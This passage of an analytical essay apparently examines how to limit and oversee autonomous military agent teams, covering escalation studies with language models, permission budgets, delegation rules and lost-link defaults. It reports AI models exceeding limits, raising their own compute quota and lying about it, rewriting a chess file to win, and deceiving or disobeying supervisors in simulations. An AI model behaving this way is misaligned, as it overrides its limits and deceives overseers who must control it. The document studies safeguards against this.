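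When two autonomous forces face each other, a clash could grow serious before anyone can call it off, because the machines react to each other within seconds while leaders need hours. Something similar has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by more than 5% within minutes, and a five-second automatic pause in one futures market helped end the fall. A military confrontation, such as one in a strait, has no equivalent operator who can pause both sides.

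*Algorithmic Stability*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, casts some doubt on this argument. It holds that the balance of AI capabilities between states is unlikely to change how risky escalation seems to them. That may be true of governments, but it doesn't settle what happens between two patrols before their governments know. CSIS also warns states against blinding an adversary when countering its algorithms, because this might set off a "dead hand", an automated nuclear launch system that the Soviet Union developed. Jamming a coastal radar also blinds an adversary, though on a smaller scale.

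Capable agents may also pursue aims their commanders did not set. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, gather resources and get around obstacles, and a more capable agent finds more ways to do so. DARPA's briefing calls rogue agents "expected" for this reason. It cites a test in which an OpenAI model was given 100 credits of computing time and told not to change the quota. The model raised it to 500 and later lied about it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reviews simulations in which models deceived others without being told to and disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes.

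Researchers do build such tests to provoke bad behaviour, as sceptics point out, but the model with the quota needed no grand ambition to misbehave. A limit kept it from completing its task. An agent that has used all eight of its jamming permissions and sees a ninth opportunity is in the same position. Unlike role drift, the gradual departure from a task over many steps, this failure can happen in a single step.

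The last argument is political. Leaders hesitate to use force partly because their own soldiers may die, so removing that risk may make them use it more often. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders have a duty not to expose soldiers to unnecessary risk, and it would be strange to keep sailors in danger just to restrain politicians. But civilians would still be at risk, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that they will be dangerously exposed if states fail to act. The better response is to make uncrewed missions harder to launch, for example by requiring the same political approval as for crewed ones.

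### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. When an ordinary machine causes harm, either the operator misused it or the manufacturer built it badly. A learning machine acts on patterns that neither of them wrote or can fully predict. If people are responsible only for what they can control, there will be some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

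Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007, in an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. A war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't answer for a weapon's choice if they warned of its limits and it then chose for itself.
3. The commander can't answer for that choice either, because the weapon made it.
4. The weapon can't answer, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
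5. It is therefore wrong to use weapons that make such choices.

Many critics disagree, and argue that commanders can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous team's mistakes because they know when they send it out that it will make some. An artillery officer answers for a shell that lands short for the same reason. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair as weapons became more autonomous. An officer can look up the pattern in which shells scatter around a target, but an agent that misunderstands a situation may do something nobody thought of.

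Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller challenged the opening premise in 2016. They argued that societies accept that a few well-built bridges will fail. If a regulator sets a reasonable failure rate, the engineers meet it and the users stay within the stated limits, a death that still occurs may be nobody's fault without making the practice unjust. This is a good answer for systems with a known failure rate, but a weaker one for the strait, where the failure rate depends on an opponent who is trying to raise it.

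Both replies work only to the extent that people can foresee what the team will do. A commander can sincerely accept responsibility in advance for foreseeable behavior. If the team makes a mistake that nobody could foresee, there may be nobody who is responsible for that mistake, but the commander is still responsible for having delegated something unpredictable. This responsibility gap is therefore a reason to delegate less in unpredictable settings, but a weak reason to ban delegation everywhere.

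### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments can test part of the worry about escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which later work builds on, tested five language models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. In each run, eight copies of one model governed eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers weighted the actions by severity to produce an escalation score.

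All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over a whole simulation. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and in some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time. These models are several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as history and for its method.

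*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer and harsher simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents, because the simulation sometimes escalated a chosen action to imitate the confusion of war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

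Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Each scenario had its own story, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but the change is large enough to worry anyone who has tested an agent only without time pressure.

The rules of the game probably account for some of the nuclear use. In each turn, the side with the more aggressive action gained territory, and a big enough lead won outright, so a concession usually brought a player closer to defeat. Some scenarios also told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that such details may be decisive. Its AI players, in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute, avoided war when they set their own aims, and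 again when one side received extra nuclear weapons. When that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves, so they can't say which difference mattered.

Models appear much less aggressive when they make single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same question five times with the options shuffled, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of escalation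 prompts. For about a quarter of escalation prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and conventional or peaceful choices.

The contrast between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because 2% is a share of answers and 95% is a share of games. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. Game rules and the way rivals provoke each other could explain the rest of the gap. By the same arithmetic, an agent on a long mission that wrongly decides to jam once in every hundred opportunities has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once if it gets a hundred of them.

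People escalate too, but few of these studies compare models with people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both models and students chose more severe actions as the exercises went on. Two rounds with students are a small sample of human judgement, but the falling agreement suggests a model that acts like a person early in a crisis may not do so later.

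### What a simulated crisis can show

A simulation can show that a model can make a particular mistake, and under what conditions. This works best when researchers vary only one condition. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same nine-round history of a conflict and asked for one final decision, varying only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The language of a prompt is not a good reason to start or avoid a nuclear war, so this difference is a weakness, however often it would occur outside the simulation.

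The rate can't be applied to real crises. Several of Touchent's nine models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, and all nine took part only when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Models may act differently when they don't treat a crisis as a game, so the rate could be higher or lower. The game also involved invented heads of state with nuclear arsenals, which is a very different situation from facing a patrol boat with a jammer.

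We also can't learn much about human leaders from these games. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that wargames have traditionally produced data about people, who bring their own careers, habits and tolerance for risk, and that AI players don't supply this data. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses language models to study conflict, acknowledges that such experiments cannot replace history, formal theory or research on human subjects.

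A wargame that reveals no alarming behavior is weaker evidence than one that does, because the next scenario may contain a trigger that the first lacked. Matlin (2026) therefore argues in *Position* that wargames are useful for stress-testing AI agents but cannot serve as safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The experiments justify some caution about orders and timing in the strait mission. An instruction to "keep the strait open" is closer to League and Dawson's dangerous objective than an instruction to watch and report is. The mission also has a deadline on day 21, when unused jamming permissions expire. A reviewer should ask how the agents will behave in the final days if they are behind on their task and still have permissions left.

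### Moving and surviving, or using force

Most arguments for autonomy support the claim that a team must act alone to work, but not the claim that it must be free to use force. Advocates often slide from the first claim to the second. Jamming of the control link is a reason to let agents navigate and share tasks by themselves. Protecting sailors requires an uncrewed boat, which need not be armed. A team can also survive the loss of half its members without firing at anyone.

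The argument from speed applies to some uses of force. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew would often be too slow. But these guns fire at a narrow kind of target that few other things resemble, and people on the same ship can switch them off. An isolated team of agents looking for hostile boats among fishing boats has neither advantage.

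Where real attacks are rare, even an accurate team will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 fast boats approach merchant ships during the three weeks and one of them is attacking. If the team recognises a real attack 99% of the time and mistakes 1% of harmless approaches for attacks, it will raise about ten false alarms and probably detect the real attack. If it fired at every alarm, about ten of the eleven boats it hit would be harmless. That would be a disaster, even though many buyers would find the team's accuracy impressive. The calculation also assumes that the opponent stages no false attacks.

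The separation isn't complete, because the agents' reports shape the officer's decisions about force, and even an unarmed boat may start a fight by sailing too close to a nervous coastguard. Planners should therefore judge each kind of action by the harm it could do, however it is labelled. Still, arguments for autonomous navigation don't justify autonomous attack, so anyone who proposes autonomous attack should have to defend it separately.

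### A decision rule

Reversibility, predictability and silence can be combined into a rule for each kind of action.

- If people can undo the harm after contact returns, delegate the action, even through a long silence.
- If the harm could become permanent before contact returns, delegate the action only in situations that the planners can describe in advance. Limit how much the team may do in one silence, and let the permission lapse if the silence runs longer than planned.
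- If the harm is permanent from the start, keep the decision with a person. The exception is a highly predictable setting in which someone can step in within moments, as with the automatic guns on a ship.

Planners should base the decision on the longest plausible silence, because some gaps can be much longer than the average wait of 18 hours. Even if contact windows fail at random, the team has about a one in four chance of losing six or more in a row at some point, which would leave it without contact for at least three and a half days. An opponent who chooses when to jam can cause even longer gaps.

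| Action in the strait | Can people undo the harm? | Is the setting predictable? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and relaying messages | Mostly | Yes | Delegate for all 21 days |
| Sailing close to other vessels | Not after a collision or a clash | In normal traffic, but not in a crisis | Delegate with a minimum distance |
| Jamming a radar that serves only warships | The radar recovers, but the opponent may already have reacted | In calm periods | Delegate some of the eight uses per silence |
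| Jamming a radar that also guides civilian ships | Not if a ship runs aground | No, because traffic and weather change | Ask first |
| Lethal force | No | No | Keep with the named officer |

The rule supports the mission's existing limits on observation and lethal force, but the permission to jam is too broad. Eight uses over three weeks may be reasonable, but the permission should also cap the uses during each communications silence and require a person's approval to jam radars that guide civilian ships.

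The rule is hardest to defend when the fast boat is heading for a merchant ship and the team is out of contact. Doing nothing may also cause permanent harm, so it seems wrong to count only the harm the team does. But with ten false alarms for each real attack, a team that fired would probably kill innocent people, and an opponent could deliberately provoke it into doing so. The objection would be strong if the team could tell real attacks from false ones almost perfectly. The planners can reduce the risk of holding fire by letting the agents warn the merchant ship and call nearby vessels, which are mostly reversible acts. They can't eliminate that risk, and a commander who isn't willing to accept it should send a crewed ship to the strait.

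## Writing the limits of what the team may do

Once the commander has decided what to delegate, someone has to write the decision down in a form that software on each boat and aircraft can apply without asking anyone. "Jam when it seems wise" is too vague. The limit of eight uses of jamming is harder to apply than some others because it covers the whole team, and the agents may be unable to reach each other.

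### From a purpose to a check

Suppose the commander's purpose is to watch the strait for 21 days, report threats to merchant ships and avoid starting a fight. A language model can read that sentence, but no program can reliably check whether an action complies with it. DARPA treats this as an open research question and asks bidders how they will represent a mission's goals and constraints inside each agent.

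Limits are easier to write than goals, because planners can start from the equipment. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for delegation among AI agents, observes that it is hard to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to constrain the resources it can reach. An agent in the strait might think of many ways to stop a fast boat, but it can act only through an engine, a radio, a jammer, a weapon or another agent. Planners can list these and specify who may use each one, on what, where and how often.

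The program that applies these rules should sit between the agent and the equipment. When an agent proposes to jam a radar, the program checks the agent's position, the target and the remaining permissions, and switches on the jammer only if all three comply with the rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes the same separation for AI agents in general: people set the limits at the start, the agent cannot renegotiate them, and software outside the agent tracks how much of its permissions the agent has used.

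*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested how much this separation matters. Three agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, shared a budget of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs. When the agents could see a live count, they still exceeded it in four runs out of five. When the software refused the 21st command, no team went over, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five runs per version is a small sample, and nobody was trying to deceive these agents. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a limit that exists only in an agent's instructions.

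The check also depends on its inputs. A program can easily compare a position with a map, but deciding whether a radar serves only warships takes judgement. If the agent's own model makes that judgement, the agent is in effect checking itself. Planners can avoid this by listing before launch the individual radars that the team may jam. A radar that first appears on day twelve won't be on the list, so the team will have to ask permission to jam it.

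### Four classes of action

Planners can sort everything the team is able to do into four classes.

- **Free:** the team may act whenever it likes and need not report each case.
- **Report afterwards:** the team acts first and tells its supervisors in the next contact window that works.
- **Ask first:** the team acts only after a named person has approved that particular action.
- **Never:** nobody can approve the action during the mission.

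Actions in the last class are forbidden, rather than left for an officer to refuse, because an officer with 20 minutes and a compressed picture of the strait can approve a bad idea, and an opponent may forge an approval. To permit such an action, the commander would have to write new orders, which takes longer and involves more people.

| Action in the strait | Class | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
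| Observe and relay messages | Free | Position inside the patrol area |
| Move around | Free | Patrol area, and a minimum distance from other vessels |
| Swap tasks with another agent | Free | The receiver already holds the authority the task needs |
| Warn a merchant ship or call for help | Report afterwards | Approved radio channels |
| Start a helper program | Report afterwards | The helper cannot jam, use force or start further helpers |
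| Jam a listed radar that serves only warships | Report afterwards | The list, and one unused permission out of the team's 8 |
| Jam any other radar | Ask first | A signed approval for that radar, and one of the same 8 permissions |
| Use lethal force | Ask first | The named officer's signed approval for that target |
| Change a limit, a count or a log, or block a recall order | Never | Agents cannot write to these files or settings |
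| Jam distress channels | Never | The jammer cannot transmit on them |

Any action that the planners forgot should count as "ask first". This will sometimes hold the team up for no good reason, but the opposite default would let the team take any forgotten action without asking.

"Report afterwards" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the average wait for a working window is 18 hours. A report may let supervisors prevent the next use of the jammer, but not the one it describes. The class therefore suits actions that the commander could tolerate several times. The checking program should write the report, because an agent that summarises its own conduct can leave things out.

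Actions in the "ask first" class need someone available to approve them. *Agent Mars* (Wang, 2026) simulates a Mars base with 93 agents in seven layers of command. The top layer sets the intent and authorises actions, the next turns that intent into plans, and every vehicle or machine at the bottom has a named operator and a named backup. The simulation cannot show how real officers would behave, but naming a backup is sensible. Without one, if the only officer who can approve lethal force in the strait falls ill, lethal force in effect moves from "ask first" to "never", though nobody decided that it should.

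### Type, place, number and total effect

Planners can limit the types of object the team may act against, the area it may act in, and how many times it may use a capability. The UN experts' draft contains similar limits. None of these covers harm that builds up from actions that are each acceptable. Eight short bursts of jamming spread over three weeks might pass for a nuisance, while eight at the same moment could blind the radars along a whole coast and look like the start of an invasion. Both cases count as eight uses, so planners also need a limit on total effect, such as how many radars may be out of action at once and for how many minutes altogether.

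Limits on individual agents do not ensure that the team as a whole stays within its limits. If each of the 20 aircraft may jam once, the team can jam 20 times without any aircraft exceeding its allowance. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives a commercial example in which fifty purchasing agents may each place supplier orders of up to $50,000, while their company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. When each order is checked only on its own, the agents overdraw the company's limit 2.4 times. A shared ledger keeps them within the limit by refusing any order that would take the total past it.

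The agents in that example also tend to make the same purchase at the same time, because one price alert reaches all of them. Agents in the strait share models and so make the same mistakes, and planners should expect them to use the jammer in clusters. A shared ledger works only while everyone can reach it.

### Counting when groups cannot talk

Suppose that, before any agent has used the jammer, the team splits into four groups that cannot communicate with each other. Each group's last recorded count is zero, so each may calculate that all 8 permissions remain. Together they could jam 32 times, with every agent following the rule as it interpreted it.

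If a team with a limit of *B* has already used *u* permissions when it splits into *k* groups, total use can reach *u* + *k*(*B* − *u*). With a limit of eight, a split into four groups after three uses would allow 3 + 4 × 5 = 23.

More intelligent agents would not help, even in the simplest case, where two groups, north and south, share one remaining permission to jam. The north may jam only if the south hasn't used the permission, but it hears nothing either way, so it can't tell whether the south has. If both groups are free to act when they see a good reason, both may use the same permission. At least one of them therefore needs an instruction, before the split, to hold back.

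*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes this argument for AI agents that share out work. A shared permission that nobody has allocated cannot stay usable in every isolated group without a risk of overspending. Heng proves more generally that an agent can guarantee a valid action only if at least one action is valid in all the situations that look the same to it. For the north, the only such action is to leave the radar alone.

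Separated groups cannot share an up-to-date count and all keep acting on it. This follows from the CAP theorem, which Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002. Under the theorem, a system whose network splits has to give up either consistent data or the ability of every part to keep responding. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018), an overview of data structures built for unreliable networks, describes a way to work within this constraint when the shared quantity is a limited resource. The method, called escrow, dates from 1986 and divides the resource among the parts in advance.

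In the strait, escrow means giving each of the four groups two permissions before they lose touch. The total then cannot exceed 8, whatever the groups do. But some permissions may go unused. If eight good opportunities were spread at random among the four groups, the team would take about six on average. If all eight appeared in one group's waters, the team would take only two, because the other groups would hold the remaining six permissions.

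Groups that regain contact can correct some of this themselves. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) uses the example of a health budget divided among pharmacies and hospitals, in which one pharmacy can donate part of its unspent share to another. A group in the strait could likewise give a neighbour a permission without waiting for a person. It has to deduct the permission from its own account before sending it. If the message is lost, the team has one permission fewer, which is wasteful but harmless.

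Planners rarely know in advance which groups will form, so they can give permissions to individual vehicles instead, for example one each to eight boats and aircraft spread across the strait. However the team splits, each group then has exactly the permissions its members carry, though some groups may have none. Planners can also limit each permission to a stretch of coast and certain hours of the day, so that two vehicles that cannot communicate never blind neighbouring radars at the same time.

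A lost reply can defeat even a careful allocation. In Zhu and Wang's example, two workers have one paid action each.

1. Worker B spends its permission.
2. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller assumes that A has died and takes back its permission.
4. The controller gives that permission to B, which spends it.
5. A's original payment goes through, making three payments on an authorisation for two.

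In the strait, A would be an aircraft that goes silent just after receiving an order to jam. The safe rule is to count a permission as used until someone has good evidence that it wasn't, however much time has passed. Under the same rule, supervisors who hear from only two of four groups in a contact window must not reissue the missing groups' permissions. The usable quota will therefore shrink on a mission that loses vehicles.

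Zhu and Wang tested their scheme by running automated checks on a formal model and deliberately crashing small programs, but did not test it on vehicles. They also assume that the software enforcing the limit behaves as specified. Escrow works even when agents cannot communicate, but it will not restrain a captured boat if the opponent controls the program that guards its jammer.

### Passing authority on

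Agents in a decentralised team constantly hand each other work, and in the process they can end up with more authority than they were given. A planning program that is only allowed to observe could ask an aircraft to "deal with" a radar, and the aircraft might take the request as permission to jam it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent should never treat another agent's message as proof of authorisation. Under this rule, the aircraft may jam the radar only if it already has its own permission to do so.

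When one agent does pass authority to another, it may pass on no more than it holds. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule a precise form. If an agent holds a grant γ, it can issue only a grant γ′ ≤ γ, which allows the same actions or fewer and carries the same conditions or more. Along a chain of *n* handovers from the commander's original grant γ₀, this gives

γₙ ≤ … ≤ γ₂ ≤ γ₁ ≤ γ₀

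so the last agent can do nothing that the commander's order did not allow. The proof is short, but it assumes that a trusted program verifies every single handover. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because one implementation that the paper cites needed about 0.22 milliseconds per link.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how such verification can work. Each agent signs the authority it passes on. Before each action, even if the grant was valid earlier, the software follows the signatures back to the original grant and checks at every link that the authority has not widened and that nobody has withdrawn it. This rule is harder to follow in the strait than in an office, because an isolated boat can check signatures by itself but cannot know whether the commander withdrew the grant an hour ago. For such a team, withdrawal has to rely partly on grants that expire unless renewed.

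Narrowing each agent's authority also does not limit how many times the team uses a permission in total. As Zhu and Wang point out, two agents can hold the same narrow permission when only one use of it remains. An agent can share permission to observe with any number of others, but when it passes on permission to jam, it must give up its own. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies the same idea to budgets in general, requiring that the shares an agent hands out add up to no more than its own budget.

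These rules matter most when agents can create other agents, which DARPA plans to include in the third phase of DICE. No commander can review each new agent in a collective of that size, so each one's authority has to derive from that of the agent that created it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that an agent may be competent at a task but unable to judge which other agents to trust with it, and therefore suggests separate permissions for what an agent may grant to others.

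A team is also harder to stop when its agents can launch other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when someone shuts down an agent, the agents it launched may keep running unnoticed, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. In the strait, the link for that signal may be down. The table therefore lets planning programs launch helpers, but doesn't allow those helpers to jam or to launch helpers of their own.

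Most of this work is less than a year old. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that proposals agree on narrowing authority at each step, but calls this an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus. It also identifies a problem that narrowing does not solve. An agent may summarise or drop part of the original task at each handover, so the last agent can have exactly the right permissions without knowing what they are for.

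### Stating the purpose or writing the rules

Detailed rules are easier to check than a statement of purpose, but they don't cover every case. For example, a boat that must keep a minimum distance from other vessels will stay away from a sinking one, even though the purpose of the rule, to avoid provoking anyone, allows a rescue.

Stated purposes fail in a different way, because an agent can follow the wording without doing what was intended. In early 2025, Palisade Research told OpenAI's model o1-preview to win against a powerful chess engine. In some games, the model rewrote the file that recorded the position of the pieces in its own favour, and the engine resigned. The model had won, but only in a narrow sense. By contrast, the model in the test DARPA cites broke an explicit limit when it raised its own computing quota.

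The team in the strait could do something similar without using a weapon. If its purpose is to prevent attacks on merchant ships, it could warn every merchant ship to stay away. The table permits each warning. No ship would be attacked, because none would sail through, but the opponent would have closed the strait without losing anything.

A reasonable compromise is to let the purpose narrow what the rules permit but never widen it. An agent may then decline to jam a listed radar because it believes a ferry is relying on that radar, but it may not fire on a fast boat just because firing would serve the mission. For this to work, each limit must stay attached to its reason, in the commander's own words, through every handover.

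Holding an agent strictly to its limits will sometimes stop it from doing the right thing, but a missed chance to jam is usually a smaller loss than an attack that nobody authorised. Navies have admired officers who broke a rule at the right moment, but a commander can get to know an officer over years of service. It is much harder to tell in advance when an agent will misread the purpose behind its orders. Strict limits still have serious drawbacks. The agent will leave people in the water unless the planners thought of an exception for rescues, and an opponent can exploit its restraint by faking the presence of a ferry.

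### The submarine B-59

Human commanders have held grave authority while out of contact before. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On 27 October, the captain of one of them, B-59, appears to have come close to using his.

The captains' written instructions covered only conventional weapons. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard B-59, said in a 1997 talk that a captain could use these weapons on the orders of the navy's commander-in-chief or if the submarine came under armed attack (*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*). The instructions for the nuclear torpedo were oral. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four boats, recalled an admiral listing three cases for using it: a hole in the hull below the waterline,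 a hole above it from gunfire, or an order from Moscow (quoted in Stricker, *Cuban Missile Crisis*). The admiral then suggested that the captains use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards.

Contact with Moscow was unreliable. The United States had sent the Soviet government a notice explaining that small explosive charges were a signal to surface, but the submarine captains later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington.

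Accounts of what happened next differ. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on B-59, says the crisis happened under water. According to the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready after hours of explosions, when he could not reach the General Staff. He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface instead. In Ketov's version, published by the National Security Archive (2022), the boat had already surfaced and US aircraft were firing past it. Savitsky believed that war had begun, and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer was blocking the stairway, and during the delay Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

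The record supports the claim that a captain out of contact mistook a warning for an attack, and several crew members later said he called for the torpedo. The evidence is weaker for the popular story that Arkhipov alone vetoed a launch. Ketov was on a different submarine, and Orlov did not witness the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov left his own part out of his talk and mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting a newspaper headline. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 omits the incident. Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, finds several versions that agree Arkhipov's intervention was important, but Ketov also credited "mere chance".

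The two sets of instructions differ in clarity. "Armed attack" depended on how a captain read the situation, and Arkhipov asked whether cannon fire from an aircraft counted. A hole in the hull is a much clearer test, but none of these recollections mentions one, or an order from Moscow. The clearer rule therefore seems not to have stopped Savitsky from calling for the torpedo when none of the three conditions applied. The remaining safeguards were other people, including an officer who slept beside the torpedo and had the only keys for loading it. The nearest equivalent in the strait is a lock on each weapon that the agents cannot open without the named officer's signature.

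The comparison has limits. Arkhipov could correct the captain because he was a different person who had seen something the captain had missed. A second agent that runs on the same model and reads the same sensors is a poor substitute. The blocked stairway caused a delay, whereas software passes on an order in milliseconds unless its designers build a delay in. But agents do not faint from heat or fear for their lives, so they may avoid some mistakes that exhausted people make. A single incident with disputed details cannot show how often people or agents would fail.

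The team in the strait has much less authority than Savitsky had, since it cannot use lethal force by itself. Its situation is most like B-59's when the named officer approves an attack and contact then fails, because nobody can take the approval back.

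## Placing intervention points and planning for silence

Any approval or other risky permission the team holds while out of contact has to expire automatically, because nobody can revoke it. In the strait, the team is out of contact for about 71 hours out of every 72. Before launch, planners therefore have to choose the points at which a person can step in and decide what the agents will do when nobody answers. The safest general rule is to allow the team's authority to shrink, but not grow, while it is out of contact.

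### Where people can step in

An intervention point is a defined moment, event or state at which a person can approve, change or stop what the team does.

The contact windows are intervention points set by time. They require no judgement from the agents, and supervisors know when to be available, so they are good times to renew permissions and correct the plan. About 21 of the 42 windows should work. But a lot can happen between windows, and an opponent who learns the timetable can jam communications at those times.

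Planners can also set a point by event, so that the team stops before a certain act and waits for an answer, as it does for all the "ask first" actions. The team asks before it does any harm, but the answer takes 18 hours on average, and many opportunities will have passed by then. Software should be able to detect the trigger without interpretation. "The jammer is about to switch on" is a reliable trigger, but "a crisis has begun" is not. Event points also miss harm that builds up from ordinary acts, as when boats gradually crowd a fishing fleet out of its waters.

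Intervention points set by state are triggered when agents have low confidence, disagree with each other, or meet surroundings outside the plan. They can catch surprises nobody listed, but they are the hardest to get right. An agent's confidence is a poor guide when an opponent has built a convincing decoy. Disagreement among the team's three models is more informative, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose each model wrongly classifies 5% of vessels as hostile or harmless.

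- If their errors are independent, the models disagree about 14% of vessels, and all three are wrong together about once in 8,000.
- If they always make the same errors, they never disagree, and all three are wrong about one vessel in 20.

Even in the good case, with 1,000 fast boats over three weeks, the models would disagree roughly 140 times, or nearly seven questions for each working window. Planners can reduce this burden by having the agents step back first and ask later. For example, if the models disagree about what a radar is for, the team leaves it alone and puts the question in its next report.

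Agents can more easily tell when their surroundings no longer match the plan if planners write down its assumptions, such as the expected traffic and weather. But the agents still can't notice a change that their sensors don't pick up, such as a ceasefire.

### What the agents do when nobody answers

When agents reach an intervention point during a communications silence, no human can answer their question, so they follow the default. A good way to compare defaults is to ask what an opponent would gain by jamming communications under each one.

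| Default | What the team does in the strait | What an opponent gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Keeps its whole task and every permission | Supervisors can't correct or recall the team |
| Hold | Stays where it is and starts nothing new | A watch that no longer follows anyone |
| Narrow the task | Keeps watching but gives up jamming | Safety for its radars, after a delay |
| Withdraw | Sails and flies home | An empty strait |
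| Shut down | Switches off engines and software | An empty strait, and drifting boats to collect |

If agents continue the mission after losing contact, an opponent could exploit this by deceiving them first and then cutting them off before a supervisor notices, leaving nobody able to correct them. If they withdraw, an opponent can end the mission by jamming their communications. Holding position works for a boat, but an aircraft will run out of fuel. Shutting down is reasonable for a planning program but dangerous for a boat in a shipping lane, so the default should depend on the kind of agent.

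Planners could also let the team do more when contact fails. Few would write "use force if nobody can be reached", but "ask, and go ahead if no reply comes within an hour" has a similar effect. That rule gives a supervisor an hour to object if the link works, but under jamming the team would treat every request as approved.

### Aircraft and spacecraft

Operators of large uncrewed aircraft load a lost-link plan before take-off. Typically the aircraft flies to a set point, circles while it tries to regain the link, and then returns to a set landing place. It can transmit code 7400 so air traffic controllers know it has lost its link. Everyone nearby can then predict what it will do, which makes this a good default in peaceful airspace.

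Responding predictably to a lost link is riskier near an opponent, who can exploit it. After Iran captured a US RQ-170 drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had cut the drone's link and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while trying to fly home. US officials blamed a malfunction, and the claim may well be false, but planners should expect opponents to try this.

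Default lost-link behaviours also fail without enemy interference. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link over Maryland. A software fault prevented it from following its return plan, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. A year earlier, the US Air Force had shot down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan after losing control of it. Lost-link behaviour therefore needs as much testing as any other function.

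Spacecraft are a closer model for a three-week mission. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so controllers send a batch of commands and the spacecraft carries them out alone. If it meets a fault it can't handle, it usually enters a safe mode, in which it turns off equipment it doesn't need, keeps its batteries charged and waits for instructions. Safe mode narrows the task and keeps the spacecraft in a condition that people can still correct.

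Engineers make exceptions when waiting would lose the mission. During its flyby of Pluto in July 2015, the New Horizons probe was set to recover from faults and rejoin its schedule without waiting for Earth. A signal took about four and a half hours each way, and the probe could not repeat the flyby. But engineers had written and rehearsed the schedule in detail, and there was nobody near Pluto to hurt. Nobody was jamming the probe either, so its controllers could treat silence as an accident, whereas in the strait an opponent may be causing it.

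### Why authority should not grow with silence

Let *A*(*t*) be the set of actions the team may take *t* hours after its last authenticated contact. The rule is that

*A*(*t*₂) ⊆ *A*(*t*₁) whenever *t*₂ > *t*₁

so anything the team may do late in a silence, it could already do earlier in the same silence. The argument for the rule is short.

1. An opponent can cause a silence fairly cheaply.
2. If silence gives the team more authority, the opponent can choose when the team gets it.
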